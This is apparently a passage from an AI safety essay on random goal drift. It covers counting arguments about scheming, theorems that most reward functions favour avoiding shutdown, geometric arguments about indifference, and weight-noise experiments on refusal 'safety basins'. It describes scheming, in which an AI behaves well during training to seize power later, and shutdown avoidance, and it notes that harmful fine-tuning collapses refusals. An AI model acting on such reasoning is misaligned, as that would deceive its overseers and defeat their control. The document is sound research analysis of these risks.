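The same happens with goals. Suppose an AI gives weight w to human survival and weight 1 − w to paperclips, and that it spares humans if w is at least 0.01. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, humans have a 99% chance of surviving. If instead w is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, their chance is 20%. Lowering the bottom of that range to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ cuts it to 2%.

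STARC does not settle how close two goals are, because it is unique only up to constant factors. In a space of many dimensions, constant factors in distance become enormous factors in volume. On the 95-dimensional sphere for the test environments, doubling all distances multiplies volumes by about 4 × 10²⁸.

How a goal drifts can determine which measure to use. If small random amounts are added to w repeatedly and it stays between fixed limits, then in the long run it spends equal time in intervals of equal length. If w is instead multiplied by random factors close to 1, it spends equal time in each order of magnitude. Nobody yet knows how an AI's goals drift, so we still have to choose between these measures.

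### Counting by shuffling rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined what "most" goals favour without using a uniform distribution over all goals. They start with any reward function that assigns a number to each of finitely many states, then shuffle those numbers among the states in every possible way to get a finite family of reward functions. By their definition, a statement holds for most reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members count for it as against it.

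Suppose an agent can go left, where it ends up in one final state, or right, where it can choose between two. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to these three states. In four of them, the reward of 2 is on the right, so going right is best. Now suppose that shutdown is one of a thousand final states, all reachable and all with different rewards. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would then avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 ways of assigning the rewards. With theorems of this kind, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter.

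These theorems count goals without weighting them by how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members of a family than others. Shuffling also treats states as interchangeable labels. Shuffling the heating system's rewards might give the top reward to 400°C and the next to 3°C, an ordering that nobody would write down and that would take a long description. A goal and its opposite can be equally common. In the example with three final states, swapping the 0 and the 2 reverses the ranking, so both orders belong to the same family.

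### The dispute over counting arguments

An argument from numbers of goals to probabilities is called a counting argument. The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, while an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

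Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalize. Wider networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually generalize better. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments provide no evidence about what training will produce, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

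They also doubt that an AI has the kind of goal the count requires, a separate part that could be replaced with any other goal. They think training produces habits of behaviour, and that talk of goals summarizes those habits. If they are right, counting possible goals only counts summaries and doesn't describe the process that creates the behaviour.

Carlsmith preferred a weaker version of the argument, which he called hazy. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training would avoid them all. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope replied that people once made an equally hazy case that large networks would merely memorize their training data, and that experiments refuted it.

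Some replies to the essay, including those from the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, defended a corrected count. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalize. One reader added that this count may still favour random goals, because a mind that pursues whatever a certain memory slot contains can be specified briefly while the slot's contents are left to chance. Another reader asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%.

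A more specific reply is that training tests goals differently from addition. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that a capable AI that knows it is in training will earn high rewards whatever its goals, so training will not change them. If so, training selects for ability and leaves the goals to chance, apart from a possible bias toward goals with short descriptions. This would explain why networks learn addition reliably without implying that they learn human values reliably. The argument applies only once an AI understands its situation and cares about later consequences, and earlier training may already have shaped its goals by then.

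Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone doesn't give a probability. But the success of neural networks on new data is weak evidence about goals that would all produce the same behaviour in training. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that a count gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how training works.

The dispute matters less for drift than for an AI's first goals. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance. The creationist argument fails because natural selection keeps the proteins that work, so evolution does not pick them at random. But premise 2 of the random-walk argument is that nothing similar selects among an AI's goals once they begin to drift. If that is true, counting is legitimate as long as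 it uses the measure that the drift produces. If the drift comes from further learning, the objection to counting applies in full.

### Does a short pointer make the target large?

If goals are weighted by description length, the human-values region may be much larger than it looks. Suppose a full list of what humans value takes a million bits. Its weight is a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point. But an AI could have the right goal without such a list if its goal were "what those people want". In a language with a 10-bit code for each of these words, the phrase takes 40 bits and gets a weight of about one in a trillion. An AI that has learned from human writing may well have short codes for "people" and "want", whereas in a language with terms only for particles, these words would first have to be defined.

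A weight of one in a trillion is still small, and every other 40-bit goal gets the same weight. Changing one word, from "people" to "ants", gives a very different goal. But because a goal can point to human values without listing them, the number and complexity of those values do not by themselves make the target tiny.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow writer on AI risk, accept that loading human values into an AI is no harder than getting it to internalize a goal that points at humanity and at "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do". They write this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and say that people could in principle solve the problem one day. But they think such a goal is itself a narrow target, and that today's training methods are too coarse to hit it.

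Their reason is that the short phrase leaves much unspecified. An AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wishes for it. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or steer people's development toward its own strange tastes. They add that if an AI had many other preferences, these would probably distort its concern for humans. Resolving each ambiguity adds bits to the goal's description length. If the phrase leaves ten independent choices, each between two equally short readings, the right combination gets only about a thousandth of the phrase's weight.

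A pointer could avoid some of this if it also covered how people would want the AI to interpret it, but the AI would have to care about that in the right way too. A goal needs less precision to fall within the survivable region. Several of the misreadings that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as permanently enforcing the values of the 2020s, would leave people alive in a future that few of them would endorse.

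## Do goals that drift at random become indifferent to humans?

A goal may also leave people alive because it has nothing to do with them. If drift removes whatever an AI wants for or against humans, the AI will never become good, but it won't want to harm anyone either. Geometry seems to support this hope, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular (near-orthogonality), and a goal perpendicular to human values is in one sense indifferent to them.

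No one appears to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction. Dearnaley describes a random walk through a space with very many dimensions, and Yudkowsky describes an AI that kills people without ill will, but neither derives indifference from drift. Despite its name, the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about the angle between two goals.

### Goals as directions

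Suppose d features describe a world, such as the number of people alive, the number of paperclips and the area of forest. A goal gives each feature a weight, and a world's score is the sum of each feature's amount times its weight. More of a feature raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. As with reward functions, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of worlds, so only the direction of the list of weights matters, and we can scale every goal to length one.

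We can compare two such goals by multiplying their matching weights and adding up the results. The sum is the cosine of the angle between the goals, which is 1 if they are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the cosine is also the correlation between the two goals' scores across random worlds. We can represent either human values or human survival alone as a fixed direction, and the calculation is the same. The cosine between that direction and an AI's goal measures how far the goal favours humans.

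A random walk gradually shrinks the goal's initial cosine toward zero, on average. Each step that turns the goal by an angle θ in a random direction multiplies its expected cosine with any fixed direction by cos θ. With steps of one degree, the expected cosine halves about every 4,550 steps. A goal that starts with a cosine of 0.5 has an expected cosine of 0.01 after about 26,000 steps, and one that starts at −0.5 reaches −0.01 in the same time. Random drift therefore reduces hostility as fast as goodwill, and after enough steps the goal is equally likely to point in any direction.

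### How close to perpendicular

Since every direction is equally likely, we can rotate the coordinates so that the human direction is the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows. The first coordinate averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

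Large cosines are much rarer than this alone implies. In *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, the mathematician Keith Ball bounds their probability with a simple picture. The directions whose cosine with the human direction is at least ε form a cap on a sphere. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball that lies in the cone between the centre and the cap. For ε up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²), which has (1 − ε²)^(d/2) of the full ball's volume. That is at most exp(−dε²/2). An equal cap on the far side covers the cosines of −ε or less, so the chance that the cosine exceeds ε in size is at most

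2 × exp(−dε²/2).

With 10,000 features, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.01, so a typical random goal is within about half a degree of perpendicular to human values. The chance that the cosine exceeds 0.05 in size is at most 2 × exp(−12.5), or about 7 in a million. The chance that it exceeds 0.7 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰. A drifting goal will practically never come to closely resemble human values or their opposite, and the two outcomes are equally unlikely.

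Many AIs whose goals drifted at random in high dimensions would be nearly indifferent to each other's goals as well as to ours. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of angles among many random directions, including the most extreme angles. This made precise the "folklore" that random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If a thousand AIs drifted independently through 10,000 dimensions, Ball's bound puts the chance that any two of their goals had a cosine above 0.07 or below −0.07 at less than one in 40,000.

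The hopeful argument depends on this conclusion, that long drift leaves a goal neither for nor against humans. The mathematics is sound, but a cosine near zero does not imply that the AI is harmless.

### Small weights still decide choices

A cosine near zero is almost never exactly zero. Only about 8% of random goals have a cosine within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. The rest have a definite leaning, which by symmetry is positive for half of them and negative for the other half.

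Even a very small preference can decide an AI's choice when its options are otherwise equal. Suppose an AI can build a factory on either of two sites that serve its other goals equally well, and people live on one of them. If it gives human survival a slightly positive weight, it builds on the empty site, but if the weight is slightly negative, it builds on the inhabited one. When the options also differ in other ways, the size of the weight matters too, and the positive weight needed to keep people alive depends on how much the AI would have to sacrifice its other goals to spare them.

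If the weights can grow without limit, drift may not weaken an AI's hostility. For example, a goal might start with a weight of −1 on human survival and 0 on 9,999 other features. Random steps then change every weight until each has moved by about 1. The length of the weight vector is now about 100, so the expected cosine with human survival has gone from −1 to about −0.01, but the expected weight on human survival is still −1. On average, the AI is as hostile to humans as before, but it now has thousands of other concerns, which will sometimes outweigh the hostility and sometimes leave the hostility to determine its choice.

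A favourable sign doesn't last either. In the walk with steps of one degree, a goal that now leans toward humans has about a one in three chance of leaning against them 4,550 steps later. If the drift continues, the sign will change repeatedly.

### Uneven spaces

The figure of 0.01 assumes that goals vary equally in all 10,000 directions, and whether they do depends partly on the units. For example, a goal might give 1 point for each living person and a millionth of a point for each paperclip. If we count paperclips singly, the weights are 1 and 0.000001, and the goal is almost parallel to human survival. If we count them in trillions, the weights are 1 and 1,000,000, and the same goal is almost perpendicular to it. A natural remedy is to measure each feature by how much it varies across the worlds the AI could bring about, but the answer then depends on the AI's power.

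Even in sensible units, goals may drift much more in some directions than in others. To describe this, choose perpendicular directions along which the movements are uncorrelated, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along them. The effective dimension is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. Statisticians also call it the participation ratio. It equals d if all d variances are equal and 1 if all the movement is along a single line, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of counting the directions in use. If n variances are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is n, and shrinking one of the n gives a value between n − 1 and n. Unevenness can reduce it drastically. If the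 second variance is half the first, the third a third of it, and so on, 10,000 dimensions have an effective dimension of only 58.

The effective dimension replaces d in the formula for the typical cosine. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, derives that the squared cosine between two directions drawn at random from the same uneven distribution averages about one over the effective dimension, when the effective dimension is large. With 20 effective dimensions, the average is about 1/20, so the cosine's standard deviation is about 0.22 instead of 0.01.

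The difference matters a great deal for the claim of indifference, as the exact chances for evenly spread dimensions show.

| Equal dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance that the cosine exceeds 0.05 in size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | less than 1 in 100,000 |

With 20 dimensions, about 1% of random goals have a cosine above 0.5 with human values, and another 1% are below −0.5. Drift would then regularly, and equally often, produce AIs that care a good deal about people's interests and AIs that want to thwart them.

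This result assumes that human values are another random draw from the same distribution. If they are a fixed direction, the average squared cosine is roughly the share of the drift's total variance along that direction. In the example with 10,000 shrinking variances, the typical cosine is about 0.32 if human values lie along the direction that varies most, but about 0.003 if they lie along the one that varies least. Uneven drift can therefore make a goal more or less indifferent to humans, depending on whether the AI's goals change mainly in respects that people care about.

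Some evidence suggests that the features AI systems learn are uneven. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) examined networks that summarize an image in 64 numbers. Their training included a term that favours an even spread, but the effective dimension stayed low throughout. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences, and that this may explain why constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, works better than expected. The post proposes testing this by asking a person to choose between pairs of options. If the dimension is low, each further answer should help less in predicting that person's other answers.

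Neither source measures how an AI's goals drift, so 20 and 10,000 are both guesses for now. The image networks show how features vary from one picture to the next, which may not match how a goal's weights change over time. The argument about preferences relies on variation among people, which reveals only the dimensions on which they differ. Nearly everyone prefers a world with breathable air, so that preference hardly shows up in the variation, but an AI's goals could still drift along that dimension.

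### Perpendicular wants and conflicting actions

An AI whose goal is perpendicular to human values, with a weight of exactly zero on everything people care about, can still be a deadly competitor. Two simpler agents illustrate this, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only stamps. Their goals are at right angles on a graph with paperclips along one axis and stamps along the other, because neither agent cares how many of the other's objects exist.

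But making either object takes energy, which is limited. Suppose each paperclip and each stamp takes one unit, and a million units are available. If the paperclip agent is in control, it makes a million paperclips and no stamps, the worst possible result for the stamp agent. Among the plans that use all the energy, each extra paperclip means one fewer stamp, so the two agents rank these plans in opposite order. If we also include plans that leave some energy unused, and every combination within the budget is equally likely, the correlation between the numbers of paperclips and stamps is −0.5.

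The cosine of zero between the paperclip and stamp goals doesn't take into account which outcomes are possible. Scarcity makes the goals opposites, because energy spent on paperclips can't be spent on stamps. The STARC distance depends on how goals rank the available policies, so the distance between these two goals would be 1, the maximum, if every policy used all the energy.

Humans are in the stamp agent's position. They need food, land, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for something else. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer that takes people apart for their atoms does not disagree with them about the value of human life, and that its choice answers the purely factual question of which action leads to more paperclips. Unlike a hostile AI, it gains nothing from people's deaths as such, but this helps them only where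 leaving them alone does not interfere with its goals.

Agents with perpendicular terminal goals tend to conflict because their instrumental goals are similar. Energy is useful for making paperclips, stamps and almost anything else, so both agents try to get it. If their instrumental goals were unrelated too, they might never conflict.

Scarcity also makes a small positive weight on human survival less reassuring. Suppose an AI has random weights on 10,000 features, each extra unit of any feature takes the same amount of energy, and the thousandth unit is worth as much to the AI as the first. Its best plan is to use all its energy on the feature with the highest weight. Human survival has a positive weight half the time but the highest weight only once in 10,000 times. If extra units were worth less and less, the AI would spread its energy over more features, and human survival would be more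 likely to get some.

An indifferent AI therefore chooses among possible worlds without regard to whether they contain people, but this kind of independence is less reassuring than the hopeful argument needs. If only one in a million of the ways to use the Earth's matter and energy would keep people alive, and the AI picks the best one by an unrelated standard, people survive about one time in a million. An indifferent AI that can change only a little will leave most people alone, because the world it starts from already contains them. That protection weakens as the AI becomes able to rearrange more of the world.

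## What happens to a model's goals when its weights are changed at random?

Random errors in a trained AI would change the weights of its neural network, and only experiments can show what that would do to its goals. The mathematics of random walks can't show this because it represents a goal as a point that moves a little at each step and is still a complete goal wherever it ends up, and a trained AI contains no such point.

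Changing a model's weights at random could have three outcomes. The model could keep its goals (preservation), acquire different goals and pursue them as consistently and competently as the old ones (replacement), or stop pursuing any goal consistently (breakdown). The random-walk argument assumes replacement. Under preservation, the weights can change for a long time without changing the goals. Under breakdown, the AI stops being a powerful agent before its goals have changed much.

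Experimenters usually test random changes in a single jump, adding noise to every weight from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One jump can be equivalent to many small steps, because independent bell-curve steps add up to a bell-curve change whose standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. Ten thousand steps with σ = 0.0001 produce the same distribution of total changes as one jump with σ = 0.01. Jumps of increasing size therefore show what a random walk through the weights would do over time, as long as no training or selection happens between steps.

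### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise to Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They wanted to know how often a random change makes a model better at a task. Let θ be the model's weights, s(θ) its score on the task, and ε the noise. The solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ],

the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least m. With σ = 0.005, this probability rose steadily with model size for several values of m. In small models, improvements were needles in a haystack. Around large ones they were common enough for Gan and Isola to call the neighbourhood a thicket, and on some tasks most noisy copies did better than the original.

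Gan and Isola report that the noisy copies were specialists, which tended to improve on some tasks and get worse at others. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and took 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings on different tasks. This number is 0 if the copies rank the same on every task and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. It rose with model size. However, a value near 1 shows only that the rankings are independent. If gains on one task generally came with losses on the rest, the value would be above 1.

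A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety comes from the training data. They trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curve, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. When they added noise to its weights, different copies continued the same straight line in different ways, following the kinds of curve seen in training. A network trained only on straight lines showed little variety, and adding noise to an untrained network did nothing useful. If goals behave similarly, noise would bring out characters from the model's training data rather than goals picked at random from all possible ones. For a model trained on human writing, most of those characters would be more or less human.

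This would be an important exception to the random-walk argument, but nobody has shown that it holds for goals. Gan and Isola mention "thickets of personalities" only as a possibility. Even their gains in skill were partly superficial. They made 3,000 copies of a 3-billion-weight model, kept the 50 that did best on school mathematics, and chose each test answer by a vote among those 50. This method got 86.7% of the questions right. The improvement over the original model came from solving problems the original had got wrong (12.3% of the questions) and from putting the original's correct answers into the format that the marking program required (19.0%).

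### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains in October and then tested whether they came from changing the weights. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. For each copy of the model, they left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to each token's score, so that the copy favoured some tokens and avoided others in everything it wrote. As before, they kept the best copies and combined their answers by vote.

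This worked about as well as changing the weights. Under the original test conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task, and each was better on three of the other six. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with fewer copies and longer answers allowed, random scores raised a 7-billion-weight model from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%.

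The supposed experts were also weak individually. On an arithmetic puzzle, the best noisy copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 examples used to choose it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In another check on new puzzles, copies chosen for their high scores averaged 69.7%, copies picked at random averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%. Most of the full method's gain came from voting among varied answers.

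Dufour and colleagues explain the match by showing that small weight changes act mostly as shifts in token scores. They predicted these shifts by assuming that the effect of noise is proportional to its size. At σ = 0.001, this correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which noise changed the model's top-ranked next token. If the effect is proportional, reversing the noise reverses the shift, so noise that makes an answer more likely is exactly as common as noise that makes it less likely. Very small random changes would then have no preferred direction, as premise 2 of the random-walk argument requires. They would also do little more than shift the model's choice of words, which is closer to preserving its goals than to replacing them.

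The proportional account fails for larger noise. It correctly predicted 47% of changed tokens at σ = 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005, though on other models, so some of their copies may have differed from the original by more than a tilt in word choice. Dufour and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion weights and do not rule out real experts near larger models.

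### Can noise produce a new character?

A November study came closer to the question of goals. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a trained model can already do many things it does not do by default, and that adding fixed numbers to its internal activity is enough to make it do one of them. For each of 17 tasks, they trained one list of numbers per layer and added it in the same way for every input. Across 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard training method whose effect can vary with the input, reached 74.5%.

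On this account, a noisy copy becomes an expert when the noise happens to push it into the right region. Gröger and colleagues tested this by making 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, keeping the 20 best at school mathematics and trying those on new problems. They found experts among the copies of 12 models, and on average a fifth of the copies they kept were still better than the original.

They then searched in the same way for nine behaviours, which included answering in a particular language, persona or format, and applying a letter cipher. Noise seldom produced these. Gröger and colleagues had measured the region within which they could alter the trained push for each behaviour and keep at least half its effect. The search found no experts for the pairs of model and behaviour where this region was narrowest, and found them for only 17% of pairs where it was widest. The three behaviours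 with the narrowest regions had no expert in any model.

An expert in this search only had to show the behaviour more than the original model did, which is much easier than adopting it fully. The trained push kept half its effect when turned by up to about 50 degrees. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁹ chance of falling within 50 degrees of a given one, according to the bound on spherical caps used earlier for near-orthogonality. This figure doesn't estimate the real chance, because noise in the weights need not push a model's internal activity equally in all directions. But it does show why a random change might often make a model slightly more like some character and hardly ever turn it into that character.

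### Safety basins

The best-studied behaviour that resembles a value is the refusal of harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested it in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They chose a random direction in which to change the weights, scaled it so that in each layer it had the same magnitude as that layer's weights, and moved the weights along it in small steps. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

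Near the original weights, all four models kept refusing harmful requests. Past a certain distance, refusal dropped almost all at once, and the models complied with nearly everything. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal holds steady a "safety basin". They found a wider basin in a larger model, and a similar pattern with other safety tests.

For a random walk, this shape means a long period without visible change followed by a sudden loss. The steps in the weights have no preferred direction, but they tend to reduce refusal. The original models complied with at most 2.5% of a larger set of harmful requests, so noise could make them refuse much less often but hardly more often. Random steps in the weights therefore do not guarantee Premise 2, which is about steps between goals.

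The collapse in refusals could mean that the model's goals were replaced or that the model broke down. A program that detects refusals by looking for certain phrases counts gibberish as compliance, so a broken model looks dangerous. Peng and colleagues report that models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing, which counts against breakdown near the edge of the basin. But they also found that models were completely broken once the change exceeded half the size of the weights. A fluent model that complies with every request has lost a restraint and kept its habit of doing what users ask, without acquiring a wish to do harm.

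### Basins for skills

A model is more dangerous if it loses its restraints before its skills, because an AI that can no longer plan is not much of a threat. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal in three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Each skill had its own basin, a range of weight changes within which performance held steady. In the Llama and Qwen models, refusal lasted about as long as general knowledge, and programming failed earlier. In the Mistral model, refusal failed well before general knowledge did. Random changes can therefore remove a model's restraints while leaving its basic abilities intact, but this depends on the model and on how its developers trained it.

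Chen and colleagues also showed, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights unchanged at σ = 0.01. Basins were wider in larger models. In a model with half a billion weights, the scores changed smoothly, with no clear plateau.

These results are hard to reconcile with the others. Peng and colleagues describe a peak, with skill falling gradually as the weights move away from their original values. Chen and colleagues describe a plateau, and Gan and Isola describe large models as sitting in a valley surrounded by better models. Part of the difference probably comes from scoring. Gan and Isola's valley is partly due to answer formats. Chen and colleagues see the plateau mainly when they mark finished answers right or wrong, but scores based on the probability a model gives to each answer change smoothly. Chen and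 colleagues argue that marking doesn't fully explain the plateau, because noisy copies often write quite different sentences and still reach the correct answer.

Because a model's probabilities change smoothly, its goals could drift for many steps before any of its decisions changed. For example, if its probability of refusing a request falls gradually from 99% to 60%, a test that always takes its most likely answer will show no change.

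### Directions that matter

Random noise does little damage because it hardly ever moves a model's weights in a harmful direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, they found that a very small move along it made every skill collapse. Ten steps of training on harmful examples moved a Qwen model in a direction along which its refusals collapsed quickly, while its scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up. The training changed something like a value and preserved the model's abilities, but that change was targeted rather than random.

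In a model with a billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1 in 30,000. As a rough estimate, a random change must therefore be about 30,000 times as large as a deliberate one to move the weights equally far in the fixed direction. Long before it is that large, it will have moved the weights out of the basin in other directions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared how well refusal survives when a model's weights are moved in two directions. The first is the difference between the weights before and after safety training, and the second is the change caused by harmful fine-tuning. Refusal survived large moves along the first but only small moves along the second. Their conclusion that any move perpendicular to the safety direction is risky is too broad, because a random direction is itself almost perpendicular to it (they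 measured a cosine of 0.008), and Peng and colleagues found random moves to be safe. The risky directions must therefore make up only a small part of the perpendicular space.

It may be impossible to isolate the part of a model's weights that holds its goals. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five models for directions in weight space that affect only safety. The directions in which safety training had changed a model most turned out to have a strong effect on its behaviour in general. When the researchers kept only the part of a later weight change that lay along these directions, training in mathematics and training in harmful behaviour both had more effect than when they kept an equally large part along random directions. Removing these directions from the weight change produced by training on a mixture of the two reduced both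 the harmful behaviour and the gains in mathematics. If an AI's goals are this entangled with its abilities, a random change is unlikely to replace the goals and leave the abilities intact, so it is more likely to break the AI than to give it new goals.

Ordinary training can also shrink the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured basin size along 100 random directions, on a scale where 100 means that noise never weakens refusal. A Qwen model's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 after it was trained on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. An AI that keeps learning may therefore become less able to withstand random errors, even if nothing it learns is harmful.

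### From refusals to goals

None of these experiments measured a goal. A model might refuse to explain how to build a bomb because it has a settled aim of keeping people safe, or only because it learned to answer certain kinds of request with an apology. A random change to the weights could alter either the aim or the habit without altering the other. The results do indicate that skills and refusals survive small random changes and break down under large ones. Under changes of intermediate size, some models lose a restraint but stay competent. If a safe AI's concern for humans worked like a restraint, losing it in this way would be enough to make the AI dangerous. Even then, the AI would have lost only one part of its goal, which is a much smaller change than drifting freely among all possible goals.

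Real drift would also differ from pure noise. An AI that damages itself has reason to notice and repair the damage, and it can test its skills more easily than its goals. Suppose it makes a random change, keeps the change if its skills are intact, and repeats this thousands of times. It cannot break down, because it discards every broken version, but its goals can change as long as its skills do not suffer. Replacement could be much more common under this process than in any experiment with a single jump. Gan and Isola take one such step by keeping the noisy copies that score best, but they did not check whether those copies' apparent goals differed from the original's.

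A capable AI would probably not edit itself at random. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models with 4 and 9 billion weights tried to improve themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and tried different noise if a test showed that the change had made them worse. A model with 27 billion weights instead compared its internal activity during answers that ran on too long with its activity during answers that finished, and edited its weights along the difference. Its edits could still go wrong, but the errors would depend on what it had measured and misunderstood, so they need not resemble a random walk.

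### How to tell the three outcomes apart

Random weight changes can replace a model's goals with new ones or leave it without coherent goals. Both change what the model chooses, so a test has to measure whether the new choices are consistent with each other. One way is to offer pairs of outcomes and look for cycles, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as with the three cities in Omohundro's example. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices, two of which are cycles. A model that chooses at random will therefore produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, and a model with a stable ranking will produce none.

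Researchers can also measure a noisy copy's errors by giving it the same choice many times. Suppose the original model always splits $100 equally between two causes. One noisy copy gives the first cause $80 every time, and another gives it any amount from $0 to $100 with equal probability. The average squared difference from $50 is 900 for the first copy and about 833 for the second, so they have strayed about equally far. But the first copy's error is all bias (a constant shift), which suggests a new preference, while the second copy's is all variance (scatter), which suggests it has no firm preference.

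Any such test needs a baseline, because models can be unstable before anyone changes their weights. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own welfare changed dramatically when the researchers made trivial changes to the prompt, or let the models sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one. But the ratings moved up or down together from one condition to the next. A model can give answers that agree with each other and still give different ones the next time, so consistency and stability are separate things to measure. The ratings are also self-reports, which may not match what a model does.

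*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) has a design close to what a decisive experiment would need. It uses dilemmas such as whether to keep a promise to run a workshop for two people or to run another for five instead. One set of edits moves the weights toward those of a model trained to favour the larger group, and another moves them equally far in random directions. The researchers record the model's choice and check whether it still answers factual questions correctly and whether it chooses the same option when the order of the options is reversed.

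A fuller version would cover hundreds of choices, including some the model makes by acting rather than answering, and would increase the noise gradually. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which uses noise to imitate damage to human language, recommends noise proportional to each weight because it makes the decline smooth. At each level of noise, the three outcomes would look different.

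| Outcome | Skills | Agreement with the original's choices | Consistency among the new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | intact | high | high |
| Replacement | intact | low | high |
| Breakdown | reduced | low | low |

Running the test on a deliberate edit that is known to change a preference would show whether it can detect a replaced preference at all. A second comparison, with random token scores like those of Dufour and colleagues, would show how much of any shift is only a bias in word choice.

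The most informative step would be to repeat the process, each time discarding the copies that fail the skill tests and adding more noise to the rest. If the survivors still made the same choices as the original after hundreds of rounds, that would show that goals are preserved even in an AI that repairs its skills but not its goals. If their choices stayed consistent but moved away from the original's, that would show that new goals can replace the old ones. Researchers could then check whether separate lines of survivors ended up with widely different goals or similar ones.

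## How does stronger optimization change which goals are safe?

If drift changes an AI's goal only slightly, the harm depends on how strongly the AI optimizes, meaning how many options it can search and how much of the world it can rearrange to bring about the one it ranks highest. The same slightly wrong goal may lead a weak AI to act almost exactly as people would like and a much stronger AI to ruin the future. The human-values region and the survivable region are both defined for a very powerful AI, so their sizes depend on what strong optimization does to small errors.

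### Value fragility

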